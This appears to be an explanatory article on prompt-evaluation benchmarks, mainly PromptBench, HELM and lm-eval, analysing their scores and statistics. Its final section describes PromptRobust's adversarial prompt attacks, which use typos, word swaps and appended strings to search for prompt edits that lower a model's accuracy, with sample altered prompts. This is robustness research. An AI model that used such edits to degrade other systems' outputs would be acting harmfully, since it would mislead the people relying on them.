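# Unified benchmarks for evaluating prompts: what PromptBench and its successors measure and whether they standardise assessment

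## What a prompt evaluation compares

Prompt evaluation measures how well a language model does a task under particular instructions. The same model can answer the same questions well or badly depending on how the request is worded, which examples come with it and what form of answer it asks for. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) reported accuracies from 30 to 80 per cent for one model on one task when only the details of the prompting changed. A test score therefore describes the model, prompt and scoring procedure together, not the model alone. Researchers have built shared tools to make evaluation more consistent, including the library that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) released from Microsoft Research and described in *PromptBench*. Whether such tools make results comparable depends on what the evaluator wants to compare.

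### From a template to a score

The meaning of "prompt" has changed. In the string "Translate English to French: llama", GPT-3's developers in 2020 used the word only for "llama" and called the rest a task description. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field's vocabulary and techniques, applies it to the whole string, as most recent papers do. A third usage is more convenient for comparing prompts because it separates the test question from the text around it. In this usage, the prompt is everything the model receives except the question, including the instructions, the requested format and any worked examples.

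A template is a prompt with a slot for the question. Schulhoff and colleagues give one for sorting tweets:

> Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}

An item is one test question with its reference answer. For example, an item might be the tweet "Two hours late and nobody told us why", with the reference answer "negative". Putting the tweet into the template's slot produces the full text sent to the model. If the model replies that the tweet sounds negative, an answer extractor, usually a few lines of code, reduces the reply to the word "negative". A scoring rule then compares that word with the reference answer, and because they match, the model earns one point. With a stricter extractor that accepted only one-word replies, the same reply would have scored zero. If the model earns 150 points on 200 such tweets, its accuracy with this template is 75 per cent.

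A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a way of scoring them. MMLU, which appears often in this literature, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. A harness is the software that fills the templates, calls the model, extracts the answers and computes the scores. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, credits harnesses with making model comparison possible, because they fix the templates, answer parsers and metrics. "Harness" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs the test, from the agent harness, the software through which a model uses tools and works in many steps. The agent harness is part of what an agent test measures, so Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error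 in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts a change of agent harness as a change of prompt.

Prompts also differ in how much help they contain. A zero-shot prompt has no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt has a handful. The examples can replace the instruction: Schulhoff and colleagues show a one-example prompt, "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", from which the model has to infer that it should translate into Spanish. Chain of thought means prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. It is a prompt method, a general recipe from which an evaluator can write many different prompts. An automatic optimiser, which searches for a better prompt by scoring candidates, is also a prompt method. Schulhoff and colleagues catalogue 58 text-based techniques of this kind. A result for one chain-of-thought prompt is some evidence about chain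 of thought, but it is limited because it tests only one version of the method.

### One grid, three questions

Take two models, three prompts and a benchmark of 1,000 items. Running each model with each prompt on each item takes 6,000 calls and fills a three-dimensional grid. Write $Y_{mpi} = 1$ if model $m$, given prompt $p$, gets item $i$ right, and 0 if it does not. Averaging over the $N$ items gives the score of one model with one prompt:

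$$S(m,p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{mpi}$$

Statisticians call this a crossed design because every level of each factor is combined with every level of the others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes the same design for responses, prompts and models. It adds several repeat runs of each combination because a model's output can change between runs even when nothing else does.

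Here is an invented grid after the averaging over items, in per cent correct.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Best | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 | 60 | 68 | 74 | 14 |
| Model B | 72 | 66 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 6 |

Which model is better depends on the prompt and on how the scores are combined. B leads by two points with prompt 1, A by eight with prompt 2, and B by nine with prompt 3. B leads by one point on the average of the three, while A leads by two if each model gets the prompt that suits it best. All five results are correct. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the average for developers who want to know how robustly a model performs, and each model's best-prompt score for people building a product, who will use one prompt and can choose it.

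Models are hard to rank because the same prompt can affect each one differently. If prompt 3 lowered every model's score by ten points, evaluators could use any prompt and still rank the models correctly. In the table, however, B's lead over A is +2, −8 and +9 points, and the average lead of one point doesn't match the lead on any of the three prompts.

In practice, changing the prompt style can change the gap between two models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, ran five models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two common prompt styles. In the cloze style, the model does not see the answer options, and the harness selects the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. In the MMLU style, the prompt lists the options by letter and the model picks a letter. Mistral-7B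 rose from 50.1 per cent in the cloze style to 72.4 in the MMLU style, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2 to 25.9, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Mistral-7B's lead was therefore 10 points in the cloze style and 46 in the MMLU style.

This case is extreme, because the models are small ones from 2023 and the two styles differ in much more than wording. Messing found that average accuracy on MMLU varied only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four rewordings. But 1.4 points is enough to reorder models with similar scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), whose tests included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, found that a single small change to the input altered the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases.

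Someone choosing a prompt reads the same table by columns. Prompt 2 is best for model A, and prompt 1 is best for model B. If one prompt has to serve both models, prompt 1 is the choice because it has the highest average, 71 against 70 and 64.5 for the other two. The best prompt therefore depends on which models it has to serve.

The table has too few columns to compare prompt methods. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 ask for the answer directly and prompt 3 asks for a chain of thought. Model A's 60 per cent on prompt 3 might mean that chain of thought hurts A on this task, or that prompt 3 is badly written. Testing several prompts for each method could separate these explanations. Messing distinguishes changes of method from changes of wording for the same reason. In that framework, two prompts count as variants only if they share the task or rubric, the inserted benchmark content, the answer format,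 the level of reasoning and the way of scoring. Switching from direct answers to chain of thought changes the level of reasoning, so Messing recommends treating it as a separate factor in the design. Romanou and colleagues use a looser test for their perturbations, which are changes meant to preserve meaning. The right answer must stay the same, and no information needed to reach it may be removed. By that test alone, adding a request to reason step by step would count as a rewording, because the right answer stays the same. An evaluator who used only this test could therefore report the benefit of a prompt method as instability in the model.

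The third reading compares one model's scores across its row to see how stable they are. A's scores span 14 points and B's span 6, so B is more stable under these prompts. A more stable model is not necessarily more accurate, since one that scored 40 per cent on every prompt would be more stable than either A or B.

A model's average score can also stay the same when the items it gets right change. If a model gets items 1 to 70 right out of 100 with one prompt, and items 31 to 100 right with another, it scores 70 per cent both times, yet 60 items have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore use a matrix for each model that records whether it got each item right under each perturbation.

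Few published evaluations fill in the whole grid. Romanou and colleagues describe the standard practice as reporting one accuracy figure from one fixed prompt, which amounts to a single column. Cost is an obvious reason. HELM, the evaluation by Liang and colleagues, covered 30 models and took about 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. Testing ten wordings of every prompt would have multiplied the queries, fees and GPU time roughly by ten.

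### What "standardised" can mean

People who call a prompt evaluation standardised may mean any of three things, and one can be true without the others.

The weakest is a common software interface that loads models, datasets and prompts in a uniform way, so that one short script can run any combination of them. Such an interface would make it easy to produce all six scores in the table above, but it wouldn't determine which to publish. The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), which Biderman and colleagues maintain, goes somewhat further. Its developers take no position on which benchmarks matter, but they ship each task with a default configuration that they consider good practice. Users can change any part of that configuration, so two teams can both truthfully report using lm-eval even if they gave their models different prompts.

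NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI bodies, defines a protocol as the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including how items are chosen, prompts are formatted, models are queried and outputs are scored. HELM was an early attempt to hold all of these constant. Before it, the average model had been tested on 17.9 per cent of HELM's core scenarios, often under different conditions. Liang and colleagues raised that to 96 per cent, using the same metrics and the same five-example prompts for every model.

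Testing every model under the same protocol makes their treatment equal, which improves the comparison, but the choice of protocol can still decide which model wins. Model B wins if the standard prompt is prompt 1, but model A wins comfortably if it is prompt 2. A single benchmark can also have more than one protocol. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU (HELM's, lm-eval's and the original code) that produced widely different scores and different model rankings. *OLMES* (2024) is an attempt to settle these choices by publishing a standard that specifies even the rule for normalising answer probabilities on each task. Models usually score nearly as high under the recommended rule as under the rule that suits them best, though on one task two small models, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, score more than four points lower.

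Researchers disagree about how much a protocol should fix. Liang and colleagues held the prompting constant in HELM because they wanted to evaluate the language model itself and not a system tuned to one task. They also kept the prompts plain, to encourage developers to build models that respond to ordinary instructions without special wording. They accepted that a model which did poorly in HELM might do well with other prompts. According to NAAIMES, scoring should always be the same for every model, but how strictly to standardise the prompts depends on the goal, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Both positions seem right for their own purpose. HELM's rule is suited to comparing how models respond when people give them the same plain request, while a test of what each model is capable of has to let the prompts differ.

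The most demanding sense is a common set of criteria for calling one result better than another. Evaluators agree on which summary of the grid counts, how large a difference has to be, and what the conclusion should cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency, points out that a single accuracy figure can describe either how well a model does on the exact items in a benchmark or how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because the benchmark's items are a sample of that population. In NIST's comparison, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

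Prompts raise the same problem. If the three prompts in the table are the only ones people will use, B's average on this benchmark is one point higher, and wording adds no further uncertainty. If they stand for all the reasonable ways of putting the request, then B's leads over A of +2, −8 and +9 have a mean of 1 and a standard error of about 5, and the table gives no grounds for preferring either model. The scores are the same in both cases, so neither an interface nor a protocol that only produces scores can determine which reading applies.

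Official guidance on this third sense is thin so far. NAAIMES advises evaluators to pick a statistic that fits their objective, such as mean accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk assessment, but treats the interpretation of results as out of scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened a draft set of practices to public comment in January 2026, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST also asked readers which common terms the field should standardise.

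## How PromptBench runs a test and which prompt methods it compares

PromptBench standardises evaluation mainly in the first of these senses, by providing a common software interface. It is a Python library that lets a researcher load a dataset, a model and a list of prompts in a few lines of code and get a score for each prompt. It also includes six ready-to-run prompt methods, and its developers published a comparison of most of them on two OpenAI models.

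Two projects have been called PromptBench. In June 2023 Kaijie Zhu, Jindong Wang and others used the name for a robustness benchmark, which tested how much typos, synonyms and other changes to a prompt lower a model's score. It had 4,032 altered prompts and covered 13 datasets. The general library followed in December 2023, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published its paper in August 2024. LLM-eval's *Papers*, the publication list on the project's website, describes the library as an extension of the earlier PromptBench. The developers have since renamed the robustness benchmark PromptRobust, but a citation to "PromptBench, 2023" can still refer to either project.

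### Four steps from dataset to score

Zhu and colleagues divide an evaluation into four steps. The researcher loads a dataset, chooses a model, writes the prompts, and then defines how to process the input and output and compute the score. Their example tests Flan-T5-large, a small open model from Google, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

The dataset loader returns each item as a record with two fields, the sentence and its label. For example, the sentence "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" has the label 0, for negative. The model loader takes the model's name and a limit on reply length, here ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the third step, the researcher passes a list of templates, two in this example. One reads "Classify the sentence as positive or negative", followed by the slot for the sentence. The other is an instruction to determine the sentence's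 emotion, with the same two possible answers.

If the researcher supplies no prompts, the library falls back on its own default prompts for that dataset.

The fourth step needs the most care. An input function puts the sentence into the slot. The model replies in words, but the labels are numbers, so an output function converts each reply into a number. In PromptBench's *Basic Usage*, a tutorial that runs the same example, the researcher writes the conversion by hand: "positive" becomes 1, "negative" becomes 0 and anything else becomes −1. No item has the label −1, so such replies always count as wrong. Finally, an accuracy function compares the converted replies with the labels.

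Both prompts scored 0.947 on the tutorial's 872 sentences, or 826 correct answers each, and the two runs took just under two minutes in total. The 46 sentences the model got wrong could still differ between the prompts. Checking this requires the individual predictions, but the tutorial's script clears its list of predictions before starting the second prompt. A researcher who wants the item-level matrix that Romanou and colleagues use would have to save each prompt's predictions separately.

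The tutorial's log also shows that a setting in the script may have no effect on the model. The script sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0.0001. According to a warning in the log, random sampling was off, and temperature matters only when it is on. This was harmless because a temperature that close to zero leaves almost no randomness. But someone who set it to 0.7 to measure how much scores vary between runs might see no variation and wrongly conclude that the model was stable.

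### Datasets, prompt methods and generated tests

The text part of the library covers 22 public datasets and 12 tasks, including sentiment, grammar, translation, mathematics and several kinds of reasoning. In March 2024 the developers added models that handle both text and images, along with datasets that combine the two, including questions about charts and scientific diagrams.

The library has four types of prompt. A task-oriented prompt states the task, while a role-oriented prompt also gives the model a role, as in "Functioning as a grammar evaluation tool". Either kind can be zero-shot or few-shot. The few-shot prompts contain three examples, which the developers picked at random from each task's training data.

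The six prompt methods make larger changes:

- Chain of thought, in PromptBench's version, gives the model worked examples that include the intermediate steps.
- Zero-shot chain of thought leaves out the examples and adds "Let's think step by step" to the end of the question.
- EmotionPrompt adds an emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career."
- Expert prompting has the model describe an expert suited to the question and then answer as that expert.
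- Generated knowledge prompting has the model write down relevant facts, which then go into the prompt along with the question.
- Least-to-most prompting has the model break a hard problem into simpler ones and solve them in order, using the earlier answers in the later steps.

The last three involve at least two stages of generation, so they usually require more computation per item than a single prompt. Zhu and colleagues included only methods that apply generally, which excluded techniques such as Tree of Thoughts that need a design specific to each problem.

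All the datasets are public, so a model may have seen their items during training, and a high score could partly reflect memory. PromptBench therefore includes DyVal, a program that generates new items for each test. Kaijie Zhu, Jiaao Chen and colleagues presented it in *DyVal*, a paper at the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference. DyVal builds a graph of small operations and turns it into text. In an invented arithmetic example, it might add 3 and 5, then multiply the sum by 2. The item would describe these steps in words and ask for the final value. The program would calculate the correct answer, 16, itself.

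The evaluator can also use the graph to control difficulty. The settings in PromptBench's *DyVal Evaluation* include the depth of the graph and the number of branches at each node. Other settings add extra links or random descriptions to make the item more complex. The evaluator can also make the problem unsolvable by deleting a needed description or adding a loop.

DyVal generates seven kinds of task, and models score far lower on some than on others. In PromptBench's *Dynamic Evaluation Benchmark*, GPT-4 scored 99.3 per cent on boolean logic, 89.9 on arithmetic, 45.0 on linear equations and 23.4 on the hardest task, finding the path with the largest sum through a set of numbers. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 16.2 per cent on boolean logic, where guessing true or false should get about half the items right. A score that far below chance suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring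 code could use, though the leaderboard doesn't give the cause.

New items make memorisation less likely, but a low score on them doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones, because the new items may also be harder. They also make results harder to compare, since two teams that use DyVal with the same settings will test their models on similar but not identical problems unless they share the generated items. DyVal 2, which the developers added in August 2024, instead uses language models to rewrite the items of existing benchmarks.

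### What the prompt-method results show

PromptBench has three leaderboards, for adversarial prompts, dynamic evaluation and prompt methods. The prompt-methods leaderboard, called the *Prompt Engineering Benchmark*, compares a baseline prompt with four of the six methods. It lists the percentage of correct answers for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on four datasets.

GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five possible answers. In Date, the model works out a date from a description. It is less clear what Object Tracking contains. PromptBench's reference page for the datasets, *dataload.dataset*, links it to puzzles about the order of three objects on a shelf, but the name suggests problems about following objects as they move.

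| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Object Tracking | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.15 | 72.48 | 39.20 | 57.99 |
| Chain of thought | 40.33 | 67.81 | 63.20 | 49.32 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 18.50 | 65.85 | 66.00 | 80.49 |
| Expert prompting | 21.15 | 74.45 | 56.53 | 61.79 |
| EmotionPrompt | 57.24 | 70.68 | 29.87 | 66.12 |

| GPT-4 | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Object Tracking | Date |
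|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.19 | 79.69 | 96.27 | 87.80 |
| Chain of thought | 85.89 | 85.59 | 90.26 | 92.14 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 87.34 | 79.85 | 99.07 | 87.53 |
| Expert prompting | 88.70 | 79.85 | 98.93 | 87.26 |
| EmotionPrompt | 90.83 | 80.34 | 95.73 | 87.80 |

Zhu and colleagues concluded that most methods work in particular fields and that none beats the baseline on every dataset. The scores fit the second claim, since each method falls below the baseline on at least one dataset for each model. Of the 32 comparisons with the baseline, the method scores higher in 15, the baseline scores higher in 16, and one is a tie.

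The first claim is more doubtful, because a method can help one model and hurt another on the same dataset. Chain of thought raised GPT-3.5's score on Object Tracking by 24 points but lowered GPT-4's by 6. On Date, it lowered GPT-3.5's score by almost 9 points and raised GPT-4's by more than 4. A developer who used the GPT-3.5 results to choose between chain of thought and the baseline for GPT-4 would have chosen wrongly on both datasets.

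Averaged over the four datasets, GPT-4's scores range only from 88.4 per cent for zero-shot chain of thought to 89.0 for the baseline. GPT-3.5's averages range from 53.5 for expert prompting to 57.7 for zero-shot chain of thought, with the baseline at 54.2. Large gains and losses on individual datasets partly cancel out in these averages. Zero-shot chain of thought has the best average for GPT-3.5 even though it has the worst GSM8K score in either table.

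The leaderboard reports least-to-most prompting separately, on two datasets: GSM8K and one in which the model must join the last letters of several words, so that "Whitney Erika Tj Benito" gives "yajo". On the letter task, which splits naturally into small steps, the method raised GPT-3.5 from 7.2 to 79.8 per cent and GPT-4 from 25.2 to 96.2, by far the largest gains on the leaderboard. On GSM8K it raised GPT-3.5 from 47.2 to 75.3 but lowered GPT-4 from 92.2 to 79.4.

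There are no results for generated knowledge prompting. The library also couldn't have run all six methods on one dataset, because least-to-most and generated knowledge have no dataset in common. According to PromptBench's *Prompt Engineering* tutorial, least-to-most works with GSM8K and the letter task, while generated knowledge works with CommonsenseQA and two other datasets.

### What the comparison leaves out

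Each cell of the comparison holds a single score, with no error bars or mention of repeat runs in either the paper's account of these results or the leaderboard. By contrast, PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* has a ± value beside every figure.

Some of these differences might be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 1.36 points lower on GSM8K with EmotionPrompt, which amounts to about 18 of the test set's 1,319 problems. If the two scores came from independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, and a gap of 1.36 would be unremarkable. This calculation is conservative because both prompts were tested on the same problems. Comparing the results problem by problem would usually be more precise, but the leaderboard doesn't include item-level results. Gains of 0.16 points, such as those of two methods with GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA, are too small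 to be evidence that a method helps.

Chance can't explain the largest differences, such as GPT-3.5's fall from 47 to 18.5 per cent on GSM8K with zero-shot chain of thought, but they may have causes other than the method. The leaderboard tests one wording of EmotionPrompt, the sentence about the user's career, although the tutorial has a setting for choosing among several. Neither the leaderboard nor the paper's discussion of the results explains how the developers arrived at the wording for each method, or how many versions they tried. They also don't report the number of calls, the tokens or the cost, so a reader can't weigh the gains from least-to-most against the resources it used.

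The tutorial includes a small run in which GPT-3.5 answers five GSM8K problems with EmotionPrompt, which adds an emotional appeal and a request to end with the answer after two hash signs. Nothing in the prompt asks for reasoning, yet all five replies work through the problem step by step. The baseline prompt probably had the same effect. If so, the GSM8K comparison between the baseline and chain of thought tested whether asking a model to reason helps when it already does so unasked, rather than whether reasoning first works better than answering directly.

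The second problem is the score. Four of the five replies reach the labelled answer, but the script prints an accuracy of 0.4, or two out of five. The tutorial doesn't show which replies the code rejected. The formats of the four correct ones offer a clue:

| Labelled answer | End of the model's reply |
|---|---|
| 18 | ##18 |
| 3 | ##3. |
| 70000 | ##70,000 |
| 540 | ##540. |

The code may have been able to handle the comma in 70,000 but not a full stop after the number. It would then have accepted the first and third answers and rejected the other two, which gives exactly 0.4. Whatever the cause, the code marked two correct answers wrong.

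Five problems are too few to show how often this happened, and the developers may have used a different version of the code for the leaderboard. But a faulty answer extractor could skew the comparison even if it was used for every method, because the prompt affects how a model ends its reply. A method that leads the model to finish with a full sentence could lose more points than one that leads it to finish with a bare number. The limit on reply length could also skew the comparison, because a long chain of reasoning might reach the limit before the answer. The tutorial sets the limit at 150 tokens, but neither the leaderboard nor the paper's results section gives the limit used for the published scores.

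### What "unified" means

Zhu and colleagues call PromptBench a unified library because it brings several kinds of research into one codebase. Among the existing tools they discuss, LangChain and LlamaIndex help developers connect language models to data and build applications, while LiteLLM lets programmers call models from different providers the same way. Lm-eval already offered a broad framework for standard evaluations. Zhu and colleagues found no easily extended library that supported adversarial prompts and dynamic tests alongside the standard ones.

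To add a prompt method to PromptBench, a researcher writes a class with two functions, puts the method's prompts in a designated file and adds the method's name to a register. This fixed pattern makes the wording of each method easy to find and check, which is useful because the leaderboard gives little information about it.

How much the library fixes depends on which part of it the researcher uses. The two tutorials differ as follows.

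| Choice | Basic pipeline | Prompt-method module |
|---|---|---|
| Items and reference answers | Library | Library |
| Prompt text | Researcher, or library default | Library |
| Maximum reply length | Researcher | Researcher |
| Translation of replies into answers | Researcher | Library |
| Metric | Researcher | Library |

Two teams can use PromptBench's basic pipeline to test the same model on SST-2 and get different scores without either making a mistake. They might use different prompts or output limits. A chat model that opens with a polite sentence could run out of space with a limit of ten tokens but answer correctly with a hundred. The teams could also disagree about whether "favourable" counts as "positive". To get comparable results, they would have to share all these settings, which PromptBench makes easy to record but doesn't require to be the same.

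The prompt-method module comes closer to a protocol, since the researcher mainly picks a method, a dataset and a model. But the tutorial lets the user run either the first five items or the whole dataset, and both produce an accuracy figure in the same format. HELM standardises more by fixing its prompts and metrics. PromptBench's developers wanted flexibility for research, so not every open setting is a defect. Still, if researchers report only that they used PromptBench, readers learn very little about the test.

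The library also has no rule for deciding when one prompt or method is better than another. Its basic output is a score for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the library may not cover every evaluation scenario, that some of its metrics may miss finer differences in performance, and that its usefulness depends on the quality and diversity of the datasets and prompts.

### The archived project

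In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues promised that the code "will be continuously supported". Microsoft has since moved the repository to its GitHub archive, which holds read-only projects "for historical interest or community forking". The archive lists the last update as 20 February 2026. OpenTrain's *efficient multi prompt evaluation of llms*, a page tracking code behind research papers, gives the same date for the last push and marks the repository as archived.

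Development had slowed well before then. A spring 2025 copy of the project's front page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists no news after 19 August 2024, when the developers added DyVal 2 and PromptEval, a method for estimating a model's scores over many prompts from a small share of the runs.

An archived GitHub repository no longer accepts bug reports, corrections or new datasets, but anyone can still download it or develop their own copy, called a fork. PromptBench had 220 forks when Microsoft's archive page listed it. If developers fix the same fault differently in several forks, "PromptBench" will no longer refer to one set of code, and researchers will need to say which fork and version they used.

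The leaderboards are on separate web pages, so they remained available after the code was archived. But researchers could add results only by contacting the developers, and none of the three main tables includes a model released after 2023, so the tables now show only how models of that period behaved. Some of these results will become impossible to check once OpenAI stops offering GPT-3.5-Turbo and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The Flan-T5 example should remain checkable for longer because anyone can download the model.

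Part of PromptBench is still used in OpenCompass, a separate evaluation platform with a module for testing models on altered prompts. The module's template separates the prompt from the test question so that the attack changes only the prompt. Users following OpenCompass' *prompt attack* instructions download the PromptBench repository and install a specific version of TextAttack, the library that generates many of the changes. The module therefore relies on the archived code, and if a future version of Python breaks that code, someone will have to repair a fork or rewrite the module.

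PromptEval is less dependent on PromptBench because its developers have their own repository. OpenTrain directs new users there and describes the PromptBench copy as historical. That repository has also been inactive lately, and its last push was 561 days old when OpenTrain checked in June 2026.

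## Measuring how much rewording changes a score

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how far rewording lowers a score by comparing altered prompts with their originals on the same test items. Their robustness benchmark, *PromptRobust*, was the first to be called PromptBench. The models they tested are now old, but later researchers have kept much of the approach, and weaknesses in its design help to explain why they changed the rest.

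### Searching for a damaging prompt

Earlier robustness tests mostly changed individual questions, so each change affected only one question. PromptRobust instead changes the prompt, which all the questions in a dataset share, so a single edit can lower the score on the whole dataset.

Write $P$ for the prompt, $x$ for a question, $y$ for its reference answer and $f([P,x])$ for the model's reply. The attack looks for the edit $\delta$ that does the most damage over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

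$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathcal{L}\big(f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the reply is wrong, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted edits. The limits on $\mathcal{C}$ are meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. TextFooler, for example, may use a new prompt only if a sentence-comparison program rates its similarity to the old one at 0.84 or higher. The attacks need the model's replies but not its internal workings, so they also work on commercial models. They are slow, though, because producing one altered prompt takes about 100 passes through the dataset on average.

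Zhu and colleagues wanted to imitate the mistakes and variations of ordinary users, but they searched for the most harmful edits, so they measured something close to the worst case. An ordinary typo would usually lower a score less.

PromptBench uses seven attacks at four levels. Its examples all start from the prompt "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", which ends with a slot for the type of problem.

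| Level | Attack | What it does | Part of the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Adds typos | "instructorr, calculate the answers" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Adds typos | "iestructor, calculate the answex" |
| Word | TextFooler | Substitutes similar words | "prof, calculate the address" |
| Word | BertAttack | Substitutes words that fit the context | "calculate the sum" |
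| Sentence | CheckList | Adds a random string | "related to KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | Adds an irrelevant statement | "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | Translates a prompt from another language into English | "Compute the result of" |

The two word-level examples change the prompt's meaning, since an "address" is not an answer and a "sum" is the answer to only some mathematics problems.

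For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten task-oriented and ten role-oriented prompts and tried each one zero-shot and few-shot, which gave four types of prompt. They then attacked the three best-scoring prompts of each type. The 13 datasets cover eight tasks, including sentiment, grammar, translation and mathematics.

Applying seven attacks to three prompts of each of four types, across five models and 13 datasets, produces 5,460 altered prompts. Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four datasets, and leaving out those combinations removes 672 prompts, which gives the published total of 4,788. The paper's footnote misprints the number removed as 2,016, which would leave 3,444. The benchmark's other published total, 4,032, is lower by 756, the number of prompts that one more model attacked on nine datasets would add.

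### The performance drop rate

Accuracy, the usual score for classification, doesn't work for translation, and the models also started from very different levels. Zhu and colleagues therefore report the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of the original score that is lost:

$$\mathrm{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered prompt}}{\text{score with the original prompt}}$$

If one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent, its PDR is 0.25. If another's falls from 40 to 20 per cent, its PDR is 0.50, although both lost 20 points. The first model looks worse if we compare the growth in errors instead, because its error rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, while the second's rises by only a third, from 60 to 80 per cent. A PDR is therefore hard to interpret without the original score.

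PDR also has an upper limit but no lower one. Its maximum is 1, which means that the score has fallen to zero. If a model's score rises from 5 to 15 per cent, its PDR is −2. A few cases in which a weak model happens to improve can therefore dominate an average. In one of the paper's tests, Vicuna's average PDR was −1.39 with a standard deviation of 5.67. With that much variation, the average is almost useless for judging how rewording affects Vicuna.

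By attack, the average PDRs were:

- BertAttack 0.33
- TextFooler 0.31
- Translation 0.22
- TextBugger 0.21
- DeepWordBug 0.17
- CheckList 0.12
- StressTest 0.11

The drops in score by model were 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large, and 0.08 for both UL2 and GPT-4. Few-shot prompts lost less on average than zero-shot prompts (0.21 versus about 0.33), probably because the worked examples still show the model what to do when the instruction is damaged.

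These averages are approximate. The paper's introduction puts the loss from word-level attacks at 39 per cent, which disagrees with the 0.31 and 0.33 in its tables. The averages in the tables also differ from the plain means of the dataset figures above them. For TextBugger, the table gives 0.21, but the plain mean is 0.26. The seven attacks rank in the same order whether the tables' averages or the plain means are used.

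Vicuna's 0.69 needs particular care because its average accuracy on SST-2, the film-review dataset, was 21 per cent before any attack, although guessing between positive and negative should get about half right. Many of its replies were probably unusable from the start. Attacking only the best prompts may have made its losses look even larger. The best of ten prompts usually scores highest partly because of luck or an accidental fit with the model, so almost any edit would tend to lower its score. This effect was probably much larger for Vicuna, whose scores on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 15 points, than for Flan-T5-large, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.5.

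### Whether the models faced the same test

Zhu and colleagues rank GPT-4 and UL2 as the most robust models, but GPT-4 had an easier test. They tested each of the other five models on prompts that a search had tailored to its weaknesses. Running the search against GPT-4 was too expensive, so they tested it on the prompts made for ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this may explain GPT-4's good result.

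Its figures for transfer between models make it possible to check. The table shows average PDRs for BertAttack, the most damaging attack.

| Model tested | Prompts made for itself | For ChatGPT | For Flan-T5-large | For UL2 | For Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.34 | – | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.21 | 0.05 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| UL2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 | – | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | not run | 0.27 | – | – | – |

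Prompts do much less harm to models they were not made for. ChatGPT lost 0.34 on prompts made for it, but at most 0.18 on prompts made for other models. GPT-4 lost 0.27 on prompts made for ChatGPT, so if each model is judged only on prompts made for another, GPT-4 looks more fragile than ChatGPT under this attack. That conclusion is also shaky, because the spread around GPT-4's figure is large and prompts may transfer more easily between two OpenAI models than between unrelated ones. Still, the table gives no good reason to call GPT-4 more robust than ChatGPT.

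### Whether the altered prompts mean the same

In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) raise the more basic objection that adversarial prompts may be unrealistic and may change the meaning considerably. If "calculate the answer" becomes "calculate the address", a lower score does not indicate a fault in the model.

Zhu and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare 100 altered prompts with their originals, leaving out the sentence-level attacks. On average, the volunteers found more than 85 per cent acceptable. That figure averages several attacks, so the rate may have been lower for word-level prompts, which lowered scores the most. The volunteers were also fairly generous. They accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", though they rejected a prompt that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'".

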